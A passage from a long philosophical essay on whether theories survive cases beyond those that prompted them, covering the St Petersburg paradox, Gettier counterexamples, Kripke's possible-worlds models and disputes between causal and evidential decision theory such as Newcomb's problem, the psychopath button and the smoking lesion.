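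Solving the game didn't guarantee success with insurance, because two other proposals deal with the game about as well as the logarithm does and don't explain why Caius would insure. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested treating all sums above 2²⁴ ducats, or about 17 million, as equally good. That cap makes the dollar game worth $25, but below it every ducat counts the same, so Caius would still have no reason to insure. In 1777 the Comte de Buffon proposed that people should ignore any chance smaller than 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores a risk of about that size of dying within the day. That leaves only the first 13 tosses and makes the game worth $13, but Caius's ship has a 1 in 20 chance of sinking, so the rule doesn't change his decision.

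The second suggestion in Cramer's letter, that utility is the square root of wealth, does transfer. It values the dollar game at $5.83 and implies that Caius should insure if he has less than about 540 rubles. We can't determine from the game which of the two curves is right, but we might from how merchants behave. The idea that extra money matters less as one gets richer transferred, but the choice of the logarithm was much less secure.

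Logarithmic utility also implies that nobody should ever accept a fair bet, let alone buy a lottery ticket. Bernoulli accepted this and called it "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether". The advice is defensible, but it plainly doesn't describe how people behave, since many of them gamble.

### Menger's larger prizes

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that the logarithm solves the problem only for prizes that grow slowly enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a game that pays $10^(2ⁿ) if the first head comes on toss n. The utilities below are logarithms to base 10.

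| First head on toss | Chance | Original prize | Adds to expected utility | Faster-growing prize | Adds to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 0.15 | $100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 0.15 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 0.11 | $100 million | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 0.08 | $10 quadrillion | 1 |

The fourth column adds up to log 4, or 0.60, but the last column grows without limit, so the player should again pay any price. Another curve doesn't help if it also rises without limit, because somebody can always choose prizes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each outcome then adds 1 as before.

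The remedy is to put an upper limit on utility. If no prize can have a utility above M, no gamble can have an expected utility above M, because its probabilities add up to 1. The theory can keep its earlier successes under such a limit. For example, the utility curve w/(w + 10,000), where w is a person's total wealth, never reaches 1. Under this curve, the original game is worth about $13 to a player with no other wealth, and the faster one about $6,100. Unlike Cramer's cap, the curve bends at every level of wealth, so it still explains insurance, and it implies that Caius should insure if he has less than about 5,300 rubles.

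The economist Kenneth Arrow said that we should assume an upper limit on utility because avoiding the paradox requires one, which is pure accommodation. Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, provides a better reason that doesn't depend on the paradox. It requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is $1, B is $2 and C is a game of infinite value. Then any chance of C, however small, makes the mixture better than $2, and with no chance of C it is worth only $1. No mixture is exactly as good as $2, so the axiom rules out games of infinite value. But someone who thinks that every extra day in Heaven is as good as the last has a reason to reject the axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The upper limit is therefore more open to dispute than the idea that extra money matters less to the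 rich.

### Smith's ten coins

On the traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and the belief is justified. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it seems obvious that it isn't knowledge.

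Epistemologists mostly agreed and tried to repair the definition. *The maturation of the Gettier problem* describes two early attempts. The first, by Michael Clark (1963), was to require that knowledge not rest on anything false. This rules out Smith's case, since he relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. But *Knowledge Without Paradox* (Meyers and Stern, 1973) describes a counterexample from Keith Lehrer. Brown has good evidence that two people in his office each own a Ford, and infers that somebody in the office owns one. He is wrong about one of them, but his true belief about the other is enough to support the conclusion. Clark's condition is too strong because it denies that Brown knows the conclusion, when he seems to know it.

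Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that a person knows a fact only if it is causally connected in the right way to their belief in it. This gives the right answer for both Smith and Brown. Goldman limited the theory to empirical knowledge, since numbers don't cause anything. In 1976 he published a counterexample showing that the condition was too weak. In it, Henry drives through a district full of fake barns, each only a painted front, and happens to look at the one real barn. The barn causes his belief that it is a barn, but many philosophers judge that he doesn't know this, because any of the fakes would have fooled him.

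*The maturation of the Gettier problem* describes a second attempt, by Lehrer and Thomas Paxson (1969). They required that no truth defeat the justification, meaning roughly that the person would still be justified after learning it. Henry fails this test because learning about the fakes would undermine his justification. But the simple version of the test gives the wrong answer for an example in their own paper. A witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's deluded mother has said that Tom was far away and that his twin was in the library. There is no twin. The witness knows that Tom stole the book, even though hearing of the mother's statement, but not her delusion, would have destroyed the justification.

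Lehrer and Paxson therefore counted a truth as a defeater only if the person was justified in believing it false. The witness had no beliefs about the mother, so the truth about what she said no longer counted. But that truth can be joined to any unrelated truth that the witness justifiably disbelieves. The witness is justified in thinking the combined claim false, so it counts as a defeater. To exclude it, they added another clause about the logical consequences of a defeater.

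Robert Shope's survey of the first decade, *The Analysis of Knowing* (1983), has a bibliography of 225 items and ends with his own definition of knowledge. In *What Good are Counterexamples?* (2003), Weatherson counts dozens of cases in Shope's book where philosophers gave up an interesting theory because of a single example.

The counterexamples were easy to produce. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* gives Linda Zagzebski's recipe, which starts with a well-justified belief, adds bad luck that would normally make it false, and then adds good luck that makes it true anyway. The recipe works against any definition that lets a false belief meet every condition except truth. Extra clauses often blocked particular kinds of luck without removing that possibility.

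Williamson also objects that people apply the word "know" quickly, whereas working out whether one of the later definitions covers a case is like applying a complicated statute. If the definition is supposed to describe the concept people think with, it is hard to see how they apply the word so quickly.

Goldman's fake-barn case drew attention to whether a belief comes from a reliable process, which epistemologists still study. This idea was useful in its own right, but it didn't produce a definition of knowledge that everyone accepted.

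### Should philosophers have kept the first definition?

Perhaps the mistake was to trust the intuition that Smith lacks knowledge. Weatherson argues that a theory can be worth keeping even when it conflicts with a firm intuition about a case. He judges a theory by how well it fits our intuitions overall, whether it has unacceptable consequences, whether it picks out something theoretically important, and how simple it is. The justified true belief theory does badly on the first test, but he thinks it may do better than its rivals on the others.

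Weatherson doesn't think this changes the meaning of "know". People who once called whales fish were wrong, even though that was how they used the word. Following David Lewis, he holds that a word refers to whatever best combines fit with how people use it and "naturalness", which roughly means being a real kind of thing rather than an arbitrary grouping. If no other natural candidate is close to our use of "know", the word could refer to justified true belief even though nearly everyone says Smith doesn't know. He calls it "possible (although perhaps not likely)" that we should keep the definition for this reason.

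Williamson thinks the proposal is worth considering but finds no promising defence of it. Defenders must name a rule of thumb that misleads us about Smith, show that people use it, and also explain why "know" refers to justified true belief rather than to whatever the rule tracks.

Williamson also denies that the original definition was simple in the way that matters. In Gettier's other story, Smith has good evidence for the false claim that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. By chance, Brown is in Barcelona. The first half supplies the justification and the second half supplies the truth, but the two are unrelated. In simple formal models, Williamson shows that the propositions that count as known under this definition are exactly those that combine a truth with a justified belief in this way. (The models assume that anyone justified in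 believing one half is justified in believing the whole, which he admits may be unrealistic.) The definition lumps together two quite different things, so it was already a little like the patched versions that followed.

Weatherson ends with a similar objection, from Peter Klein. Some beliefs are justified partly because they are true, while others are justified and true only by coincidence, and Gettier's cases suggest that the two groups together don't form one natural kind. Weatherson finds this argument compelling at first sight and notes that few of Shope's other examples could support one like it. The argument doesn't have to rest entirely on the verdict about Smith, because the example also shows what is wrong with the definition.

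Williamson conjectures that knowledge has no definition of the kind the later theorists wanted. If he is right, they failed because they were looking for the wrong sort of theory, not because they misjudged cases, and each clause they added only delayed that discovery.

### The parameter that paid off

More complicated theories can also be better ones. In the 1940s and 1950s, logicians had good formal models for words such as "not" and "all", but not for "necessarily" and "possibly". Knowing that a sentence is true isn't enough to tell whether it is necessarily true. Rudolf Carnap kept roughly the existing models and treated a sentence as necessary if it was true in all of them. Williamson explains that this worked poorly, partly because no proof system could capture exactly the inferences that were valid on this approach.

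Saul Kripke instead put a set of possible worlds inside each model. A sentence is necessary at a world if it is true at every world accessible from there, and possible if it is true at at least one of them. This adds two adjustable parts, the worlds and the accessibility relation between them. Adjusting the relation lets the same definitions cover different kinds of possibility. If "possible" means "permitted", for example, the actual world needn't be accessible from itself, because people do things they aren't permitted to do.

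These additions were more flexible than any clause about false grounds, so counting parameters doesn't explain why they succeeded. They succeeded because they settled more cases. Once a theorist has fixed the worlds, what is true at each, and which are accessible from which, the truth of every sentence built with "necessarily" and "possibly" follows. The theorist also can't adjust the accessibility relation to get one awkward sentence right without affecting others. If every world is accessible from itself, for example, then whatever is true is possible.

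Kripke's models were also useful for problems unrelated to the original one. Linguists used them to analyze "must" and "might", economists to model what people know about each other's knowledge, and computer scientists to reason about programs. In the computer science version, worlds are states of a computer, and one state is accessible from another if running a program can lead from the second to the first. By contrast, Lehrer and Paxson's clauses about defeaters led mostly to more discussion of that same topic.

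None of this was certain in 1963, when Clark's condition appeared and Kripke's models were still new. Williamson offers no formula for telling a good addition from a bad one in advance, and he suspects that Kripke's success encouraged linguists to add parameters too readily. Some now add one for standards of taste, so that "rhubarb is delicious" and "rhubarb is disgusting" can both be true even though the speakers really disagree. He thinks the existing treatment of context may already be enough. If each speaker is talking only about their own taste, both are right and they don't really disagree. If each claims to speak for both of them, they really disagree and both are wrong.

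## Does causal decision theory work beyond the cases that prompted it?

*Rational Decision Theory*, Brad Armendt's 1983 dissertation, describes the first versions of causal decision theory as designed to deal with cases that were problems for Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory, among them Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the smoking gene. Because the theory was designed to get those cases right, a better test is how it does on other decisions, including some that critics thought up decades later.

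### From two boxes to a general theory

Two-boxers think that the contents of the opaque box would be the same whichever option the agent chose. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which first appeared in 1978, built a general theory on sentences of this kind. Someone weighing a major decision, they wrote, should ask of each act what would happen if she performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, and the agent weights each outcome by her confidence in the matching one:

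value of A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of Cr(if I did A, O would result) × U(O)

This works only if there is always a fact about what would have happened. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would have landed, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. The agent gives each a probability of zero, so the theory assigns the bet a value of zero and permits her to take it.

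David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) avoids this by using what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does, and it can include chances, such as a 50% chance of losing $100 if she took the bet. The hypotheses serve as the states in the usual CDT formula, each weighted by the agent's credence in it.

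The student who was deciding whether to study shows how this works without any predictor. Her chance of passing was 90% with study and 20% without, and these hypotheses would produce those figures:

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 20% | 1 | 5 |
| She would pass only if she studied | 70% | 1 | −2 |
| She would fail either way | 10% | −8 | −2 |

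The totals are the same as under EDT, 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

Brian Skyrms distrusted ordinary counterfactuals because they are ambiguous, so his theory uses hypotheses about the factors outside the agent's influence that causally affect the outcome. Gallow proves that Skyrms's theory and Lewis's agree under fairly mild assumptions, and that both reduce to Gibbard and Harper's when every act would have a determinate result. All three favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so that verdict doesn't depend on which formulation is chosen. Armendt gave causal decision theory a foundation of the kind its competitors already had, which provides a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on its verdicts in particular cases.

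Causal decision theory (CDT) distinguishes between bringing something about and being a sign of it. People who see therapists are more anxious than average, but nobody should cancel an appointment to avoid being anxious. The distinction also applies to cases without a predictor. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes two prisoners who think alike, so that each is 80% confident the other will make the same choice. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Counting each year as −1, evidential decision theory favours silence, which it values at −2.4, over confessing, which it values at −4. Under CDT, a prisoner should confess, because confessing saves her three years if her partner confesses and one year if her partner doesn't.

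This is still Newcomb's problem with a partner in place of the predictor, so anyone who one-boxes will probably want to stay silent. In most everyday decisions, choosing an act gives the agent no new evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, so CDT and EDT agree on the value of every option. CDT's good record in ordinary life is therefore no evidence that it is better than EDT. The theories disagree only when a choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, as in the later cases.

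### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper discussed a case that is a problem for their own theory. A man meets Death in the market at Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides all night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Suppose Death has already predicted where the man will be, and is very good at this. If the man becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he should expect Death to be there, so CDT favours staying. If he then decides to stay, CDT favours going to Aleppo for the same reason.

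Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) assigns numbers to the case. Death is a perfect predictor, the man values his life at $1,000, and the journey costs $1. If he starts out 90% confident that he will stay, he is also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 to him, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. If he starts out 90% confident that he will flee, staying is worth more. EDT recommends staying in both cases, because he will die in either city and staying saves him $1.

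Without the fare, this isn't clearly an objection to CDT. The two cities are equally hopeless, so failing to choose between them does no harm. The problem is more serious when one option is obviously safe.

### The psychopath button

Egan supplied a case beyond those that prompted causal decision theory. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them but would much rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Should he press it?

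Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100, and leaving things as they are at 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 5%, but 95% given that he presses the button.

CDT: value of pressing = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

EDT: value of pressing = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5

Not pressing is worth 0 under both theories, so CDT favours pressing and EDT doesn't. Egan thought pressing was plainly irrational, and reported that nearly everyone agreed. Responses were more mixed for a companion case, in which Mary wonders whether to shoot someone but knows that most people who try have a brain lesion that spoils their aim.

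Egan had been a causal decision theorist, persuaded partly by the case of Susan and the smoking lesion. He thought CDT permits Susan to smoke and Paul to press the button for the same reason, because it holds fixed the agent's credences about the causal facts. Pressing can't make Paul a psychopath, so CDT permits it. But the theory's slogan was to do what you expect will bring about the best results, and Paul expects that if he presses the button, doing so will kill him.

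Egan makes a similar point with an oracle. If an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite someone, the sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs is pointless, but CDT can favour it if the person's credences about what the poison would achieve stay fixed. Egan had no alternative theory to offer, though he said he wished he had.

Some philosophers deny that the button case adds anything. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (by a different Williamson from the critic of counterexamples) reaches a similar conclusion from what causalists are already committed to in Newcomb problems. If they are right, a two-boxer who refuses to press is inconsistent. But Egan was a two-boxer by training when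 the case changed his mind, so the judgment against pressing doesn't just repeat the one-boxer's judgment. It is at least new evidence about what people find rational, from someone who had no motive to reach that judgment.

### Thinking until the numbers settle

The figure of 4.5, and so CDT's verdict in favour of pressing, depends on Paul's being almost sure that he won't press. On the simplifying assumption that not pressing would prove he isn't a psychopath, his credence that he is one is 95% of his credence that he will press. If he has a 5% credence that he is a psychopath, his credence that he will press is therefore about 5.3%.

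James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, replies that Paul has stopped thinking too soon. Once he sees that pressing has the higher value, he has learned something. He regards himself as someone who does what CDT favours, so he should become more confident that he will press, and hence that he is a psychopath. If his credence that he will press rises to 15%, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 14.25%, and pressing is worth 0.8575 × 10 − 0.1425 × 100, or about −5.7. Now he should become less confident that he will press. This goes on until the two options have equal value. Writing p for his credence that he is a psychopath:

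10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 0, so p = 1/11

At that point Paul is about 9% confident that he is a psychopath and just under 10% confident that he will press the button. Levinstein and Soares calculate that the man in Damascus ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay and 49.95% confident that he will flee.

This reply has an advantage over most of the clauses that epistemologists added to the definition of knowledge. It rests on the principle that one shouldn't act while free and relevant evidence is still unused, which people can accept without considering the button case. It also draws on a general model of deliberation that Skyrms published in 1990, long before Egan's paper. It corrects the claim that CDT straightforwardly recommends pressing. As Schwarz puts it, a rational agent in Paul's position should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

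But Paul still has to act. Joyce holds that in Damascus the man may go either way once deliberation has settled. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT then determines only what the agent should believe, not what he should do. Levinstein and Soares object that a theory of choice ought to guide choices, and that Joyce's answer permits the man to pay $1 to flee to a city where he is sure to die. The parallel answer about the button is worse, because it makes pressing permissible. If Paul presses, he is still 95% likely to be a psychopath, despite his earlier deliberation. Anyone who shares Egan's verdict thinks pressing is wrong, and so can't accept an answer that ranks pressing and not pressing equally.

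### Ratifiability

Another approach judges a choice by how it will seem once the agent has made it. Richard Jeffrey called an option ratifiable if, assuming the agent chooses it, no other option has a higher expected value. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who assumes that she will take one box expects the million to be there, so she expects that taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more, and one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable because its expected value is $1,000 higher whichever choice she assumes she will make.

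Applied to the button, the test gives these values:

| | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming Paul presses | −94.5 | 0 |
| Assuming he doesn't | 10 | 0 |

If Paul presses the button, he should wish he hadn't, and if he doesn't, he has reason to press it. Neither option is ratifiable, and the same is true of staying and fleeing in Damascus. Wedgwood (2011), in *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem*, takes this to refute the rule, since leaving the button alone is plainly rational and Paul's situation is not paradoxical. A defender could use ratifiability as a tie-breaker that applies only when some option is ratifiable. That would avoid ruling out every option, but she would need a second rule for cases where no option is ratifiable, and those cases were the reason for looking beyond CDT.

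### Wedgwood's benchmark

Wedgwood aimed to accommodate Egan's examples in a principled way while staying as close as possible to CDT. His title comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, where Frodo wishes the trouble hadn't come in his time and Gandalf answers that people can only decide what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood concludes that a decision should depend only on how the options compare within each possible state of the world, not on how one state compares with another.

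He therefore sets a benchmark for each state, which in the standard version is the average value of all the options there, and scores each option by how far it is above or below that. From EDT he takes the idea that each option's probabilities should assume that the agent chooses it:

score of A = the sum, over all states S, of Cr(S | A) × (U(A, S) − benchmark for S)

In Newcomb's problem, the benchmark is always halfway between the two payoffs, so two-boxing scores +500 and one-boxing −500. In the button case, the benchmark is −50 if Paul is a psychopath and 5 if he isn't. Pressing scores 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × 5 = −47.25, and not pressing scores −5 if not pressing proves that Paul isn't a psychopath. So Wedgwood gets both of the verdicts he wanted, which are to take both boxes and not to press the button.

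Wedgwood also gives a reason for using conditional probabilities that doesn't depend on the button cases. It may be true that it is raining and that I don't believe it is. Even with excellent evidence for this claim, I shouldn't believe it, because believing it would make it false. Whether I should believe a claim depends on how probable it is given that I believe it, and he thinks the same holds for choice.

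The theory does much worse on cases that Wedgwood didn't start from. Schwarz's *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* (2013) adds a third option, X, which is terrible in both states. With death at −90 and the agent's choice between the first two options settling whether he is a psychopath, the figures are:

| | Value if a psychopath | Value if not | Score if a psychopath | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
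| Press | −90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 | −110 | −10 |

Pressing now scores 10 and not pressing scores 0, so the agent should press. The only change is the addition of X, an option nobody would consider. X lowers the benchmark for psychopaths so far that dying looks better than average.

Wedgwood suggests removing "insane" options before calculating the benchmark, including any dominated option, meaning one that another option beats in every state. In Newcomb's problem, this would remove one-boxing and leave only two-boxing. Schwarz also finds a case in which a dominated option gets the highest score. An agent and her twin can each press a red button, a green button or neither, and she is confident that they will choose alike. Pressing neither pays $60 for certain. Pressing green never pays more than $55, and pays nothing if the twin presses it too.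 Green still scores highest, at −30, while red gets −35 and neither gets −40. Pressing neither scores lowest because red would have paid $200 if the twin had pressed neither.

The same point can be made with a smaller change, which keeps the original two options and leaves death at −90 but makes a world without psychopaths worth 100. Pressing then scores −45 and not pressing −50, so the agent should press a button that he is virtually certain will kill him. If that certainty made pressing irrational before, a bigger prize that he won't live to enjoy shouldn't make it rational.

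### Briggs's election

By this stage, each theory had cases it handled badly. Rachael Briggs's *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010) argues that we should expect this. Briggs treats a decision as an election in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option. These selves have the same values but different evidence, because each has learned what she chose. Briggs sets out two conditions that a good decision rule should meet and proves that no rule can always meet both. The conditions are, roughly, that the rule should rank one option above another if every self prefers it, and that the ranking of two options should depend only on the selves who would choose one of them.

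Three options are enough to see the conflict. Suppose a perfect predictor has arranged these payoffs:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Choose B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Choose C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The self who chooses A knows that the first column is the real one, the self who chooses B knows it is the second, and so on. The A-self and the B-self both prefer A to B. The C-self doesn't, but by the second condition her opinion is irrelevant to that comparison, so the rule must rank A above B just as if she agreed. By the same reasoning, it must rank B above C and C above A, but no ranking can contain this cycle. Letting the selves report how strongly they prefer each option doesn't help, because the argument holds whatever strengths they report.

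EDT breaks the first condition in Newcomb's problem, where the agent would prefer to have two-boxed whichever option she chose. Under CDT, the ranking of two options can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose a third, and under Wedgwood's theory it can depend on how good the third option is. Some awkward cases are therefore unavoidable, and a single one doesn't by itself show that a theory is badly constructed. But the result doesn't make all theories equally good, since some may fail more often or more badly than others.

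### Paying for an empty box

Two-boxers can accept ending Newcomb's problem poorer than one-boxers because they think the predictor gave them less to choose from. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case where two-boxers can't use that excuse because the agent can walk away without losing anything.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both of them believe that her prediction is 75% likely to be accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with a probability of only 25%:

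expected result = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Under EDT, the buyer should decline. A causal buyer reasons that the contents are already fixed and that the seller can have predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains $3. His credences that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, which means at least one of them is 50% or higher. Buying that box seems to offer an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

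In a second version, a buyer who follows causal decision theory is certain to lose money. The boxes go on sale on Tuesday, and on Monday the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. On Monday the buyer treats his Tuesday choice as an event to predict. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

The seller needs only to beat a coin toss, which weakens the reply causalists might give that nobody could predict them well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal buyer still values one of the boxes above its price, and she makes about five cents a sale. People are often predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won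 61% more often than it lost. And if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

The buyer could make money on average by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But under CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than picking a box, so a causal buyer may not toss it. The seller could also watch for coin-tossing and empty both boxes if she sees it.

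Someone could also accept the loss and maintain that the reasoning behind it is sound. On this view, paying on Monday is no worse than a two-boxer paying, before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, to bind herself to one-box. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the comparison fails. A two-boxer changes her mind because she can no longer influence what is in the box once the prediction is made, and no such loss of influence occurs between Monday and Tuesday.

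The buyer could instead choose a whole plan on Monday and stick to it. He would then refuse the $0.20 deal, but he would still buy a box in the original offer, where planning makes no difference because there is only one choice. Planning also changes the answer to Newcomb's problem if the agent makes a trivial choice, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor studies her. The best plan from that point includes one-boxing, but without the earlier choice she should two-box. Few causalists will want the answer to depend on whether she had a trivial choice to make first.

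### Do the repairs share a principle?

The seller's offer is a useful test of the repairs because it came after them and played no part in their design. Joyce's deliberation doesn't stop the purchase, because a buyer torn equally between the boxes thinks each is at least 50% likely to be full, so both still look better than declining. No option is ratifiable unless the buyer can choose by flipping a coin. Wedgwood's theory also recommends buying. If the seller predicted that the buyer would decline, both boxes are full, and declining falls $1.33 below the benchmark. Declining scores about −1.08 overall, while buying a box scores between −0.83 and −0.58, depending on what the seller predicts when she is wrong.

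| | Newcomb's problem | Psychopath button | Seller's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, no deliberation | Two boxes | Press | Buy |
| CDT, deliberating to equilibrium | Two boxes | Either | Buy |
| Ratifiability | Two boxes | No acceptable option | No acceptable option |
| Wedgwood's benchmark | Two boxes | Don't press | Buy |
| EDT | One box | Don't press | Decline |

The repairs share the idea that an act should still look good to someone who knows she is doing it. This idea is reasonable and explains what is uncomfortable about all these cases. But it doesn't determine what to do when no act meets the standard, and theorists have filled that gap in different ways. Joyce's addition is the least tailored to a particular case. Fusco (2023) has since used the dependence of credences on the decision to defend CDT against a newer challenge from Adam Elga, which involves the laws of nature instead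 of a button, so the idea applies beyond the original cases.

Wedgwood's benchmark looks more like a parameter fitted to the original cases. An alternative rule subtracts the value of the best option in each state instead of the average. It also favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and not pressing the button, so those cases gave no reason to prefer the average. Adding X no longer matters, because X is never the best option, and the rule even favours declining the seller's offer. But it can also give the wrong answer. When a world without psychopaths is worth 100 and death −90, pressing falls 90 short of the best option and not pressing falls 100 short, so under this rule the agent should still press.

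Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss one more repair, which comes from economists' work on choice when the probabilities are unclear. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. He therefore declines both boxes. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, since that pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities. With suitable sets of probabilities, the same rule stops Paul from pressing the button and keeps the man in Damascus. But suppose a friendlier seller puts $3 only in the box she predicts the buyer will take. If her predictions are 75% accurate, buying either box gains $1.25 on average. The buyer can still judge each box by a set of probabilities on which it is probably empty, so he declines this offer too.

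## Does the smoking lesion show that evidential decision theory is wrong?

Newcomb's problem can't settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, because philosophers disagree about what the agent should do in it. Causalists wanted a case with the same structure and an answer that nearly everyone accepts, and the smoking lesion seemed to have both.

In the late 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, like the tobacco companies, proposed that smoking and lung cancer had a common cause, which he suggested might be a gene. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers kept the hypothesis as a thought experiment because, if it were true, giving up cigarettes would protect nobody. They used it against Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory. Schwarz says in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that almost everyone agrees the theory's apparent advice to Susan is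 wrong.

Susan can follow EDT, know that her genes came first, and still treat smoking as bad news about which genes she has. Critics sometimes overstate the charge against EDT by overlooking this. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), for example, attributes to EDT the belief that smoking retroactively changes the smoker's genes.

One-boxers can at least cite their winnings in defense of their choice, but abstainers have no similar defense. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, everyone who has it gets cancer, and nobody else does. With Schwarz's earlier values of 1 for smoking and −10 for cancer, people average −4 if they all smoke and −5 if they all abstain. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proves more generally that making a whole population follow CDT serves it at least as well as making it follow EDT, provided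 that people's beliefs are accurate and the theory affects them only through what they do. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory somebody follows, but it is reasonable for the lesion.

### The tickle defence

The best-known reply denies that EDT tells Susan to abstain. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, and people can usually tell when they have an urge. Ellery Eells developed this reply in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). Philosophers call it the tickle defence, where the tickle is whatever Susan feels before she decides.

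Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel the urge, against 10% of the rest. Of those with the urge, 80% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do. Among 1,000 people, half of them with the lesion, the numbers come out like this:

| | Lesion | No lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Urge, abstains | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| No urge, smokes | 5 | 45 | 10% |
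| No urge, abstains | 45 | 405 | 10% |
| All smokers | 365 | 85 | 81% |
| All abstainers | 135 | 415 | 25% |

If Susan uses only the last two rows, smoking is worth 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 under EDT and abstaining is worth −2.5, so she should abstain. But if she notices the urge, her chance of having the lesion is 90% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth −8 and abstaining −9, so she should smoke. The urge screens off the correlation, meaning that once she knows about it, her choice is no further evidence about the lesion.

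Anyone who reasons from evidence should use all the evidence she has, and Susan's includes her urge to smoke. The defence therefore follows from a general principle, rather than from a clause added to EDT to handle this one case. But it assumes that the lesion affects smoking only through what people want or believe, and that Susan knows what she wants.

### Can Susan be wrong about what she wants?

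Arif Ahmed accepts the tickle defence in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He thinks most supposedly realistic Newcomb problems fail for this sort of reason, and that the exceptions are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither theory's advice is obviously wrong.

Schwarz objects to the second assumption. EDT tells an agent to choose by the beliefs and desires she actually has, and she can follow it perfectly without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that Susan would learn about her desire by deliberating, since she would notice herself becoming confident that she will smoke. Schwarz answers that if she has become certain of it, she has already decided, and if she is only fairly confident, the news that she will smoke is still bad.

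Another of Ahmed's arguments doesn't assume that Susan knows all her desires. Suppose she knows that smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for that reason. Then abstaining would be evidence only that she avoids bad news, which has nothing to do with her genes. So smoking would not be worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition, so the case is inconsistent.

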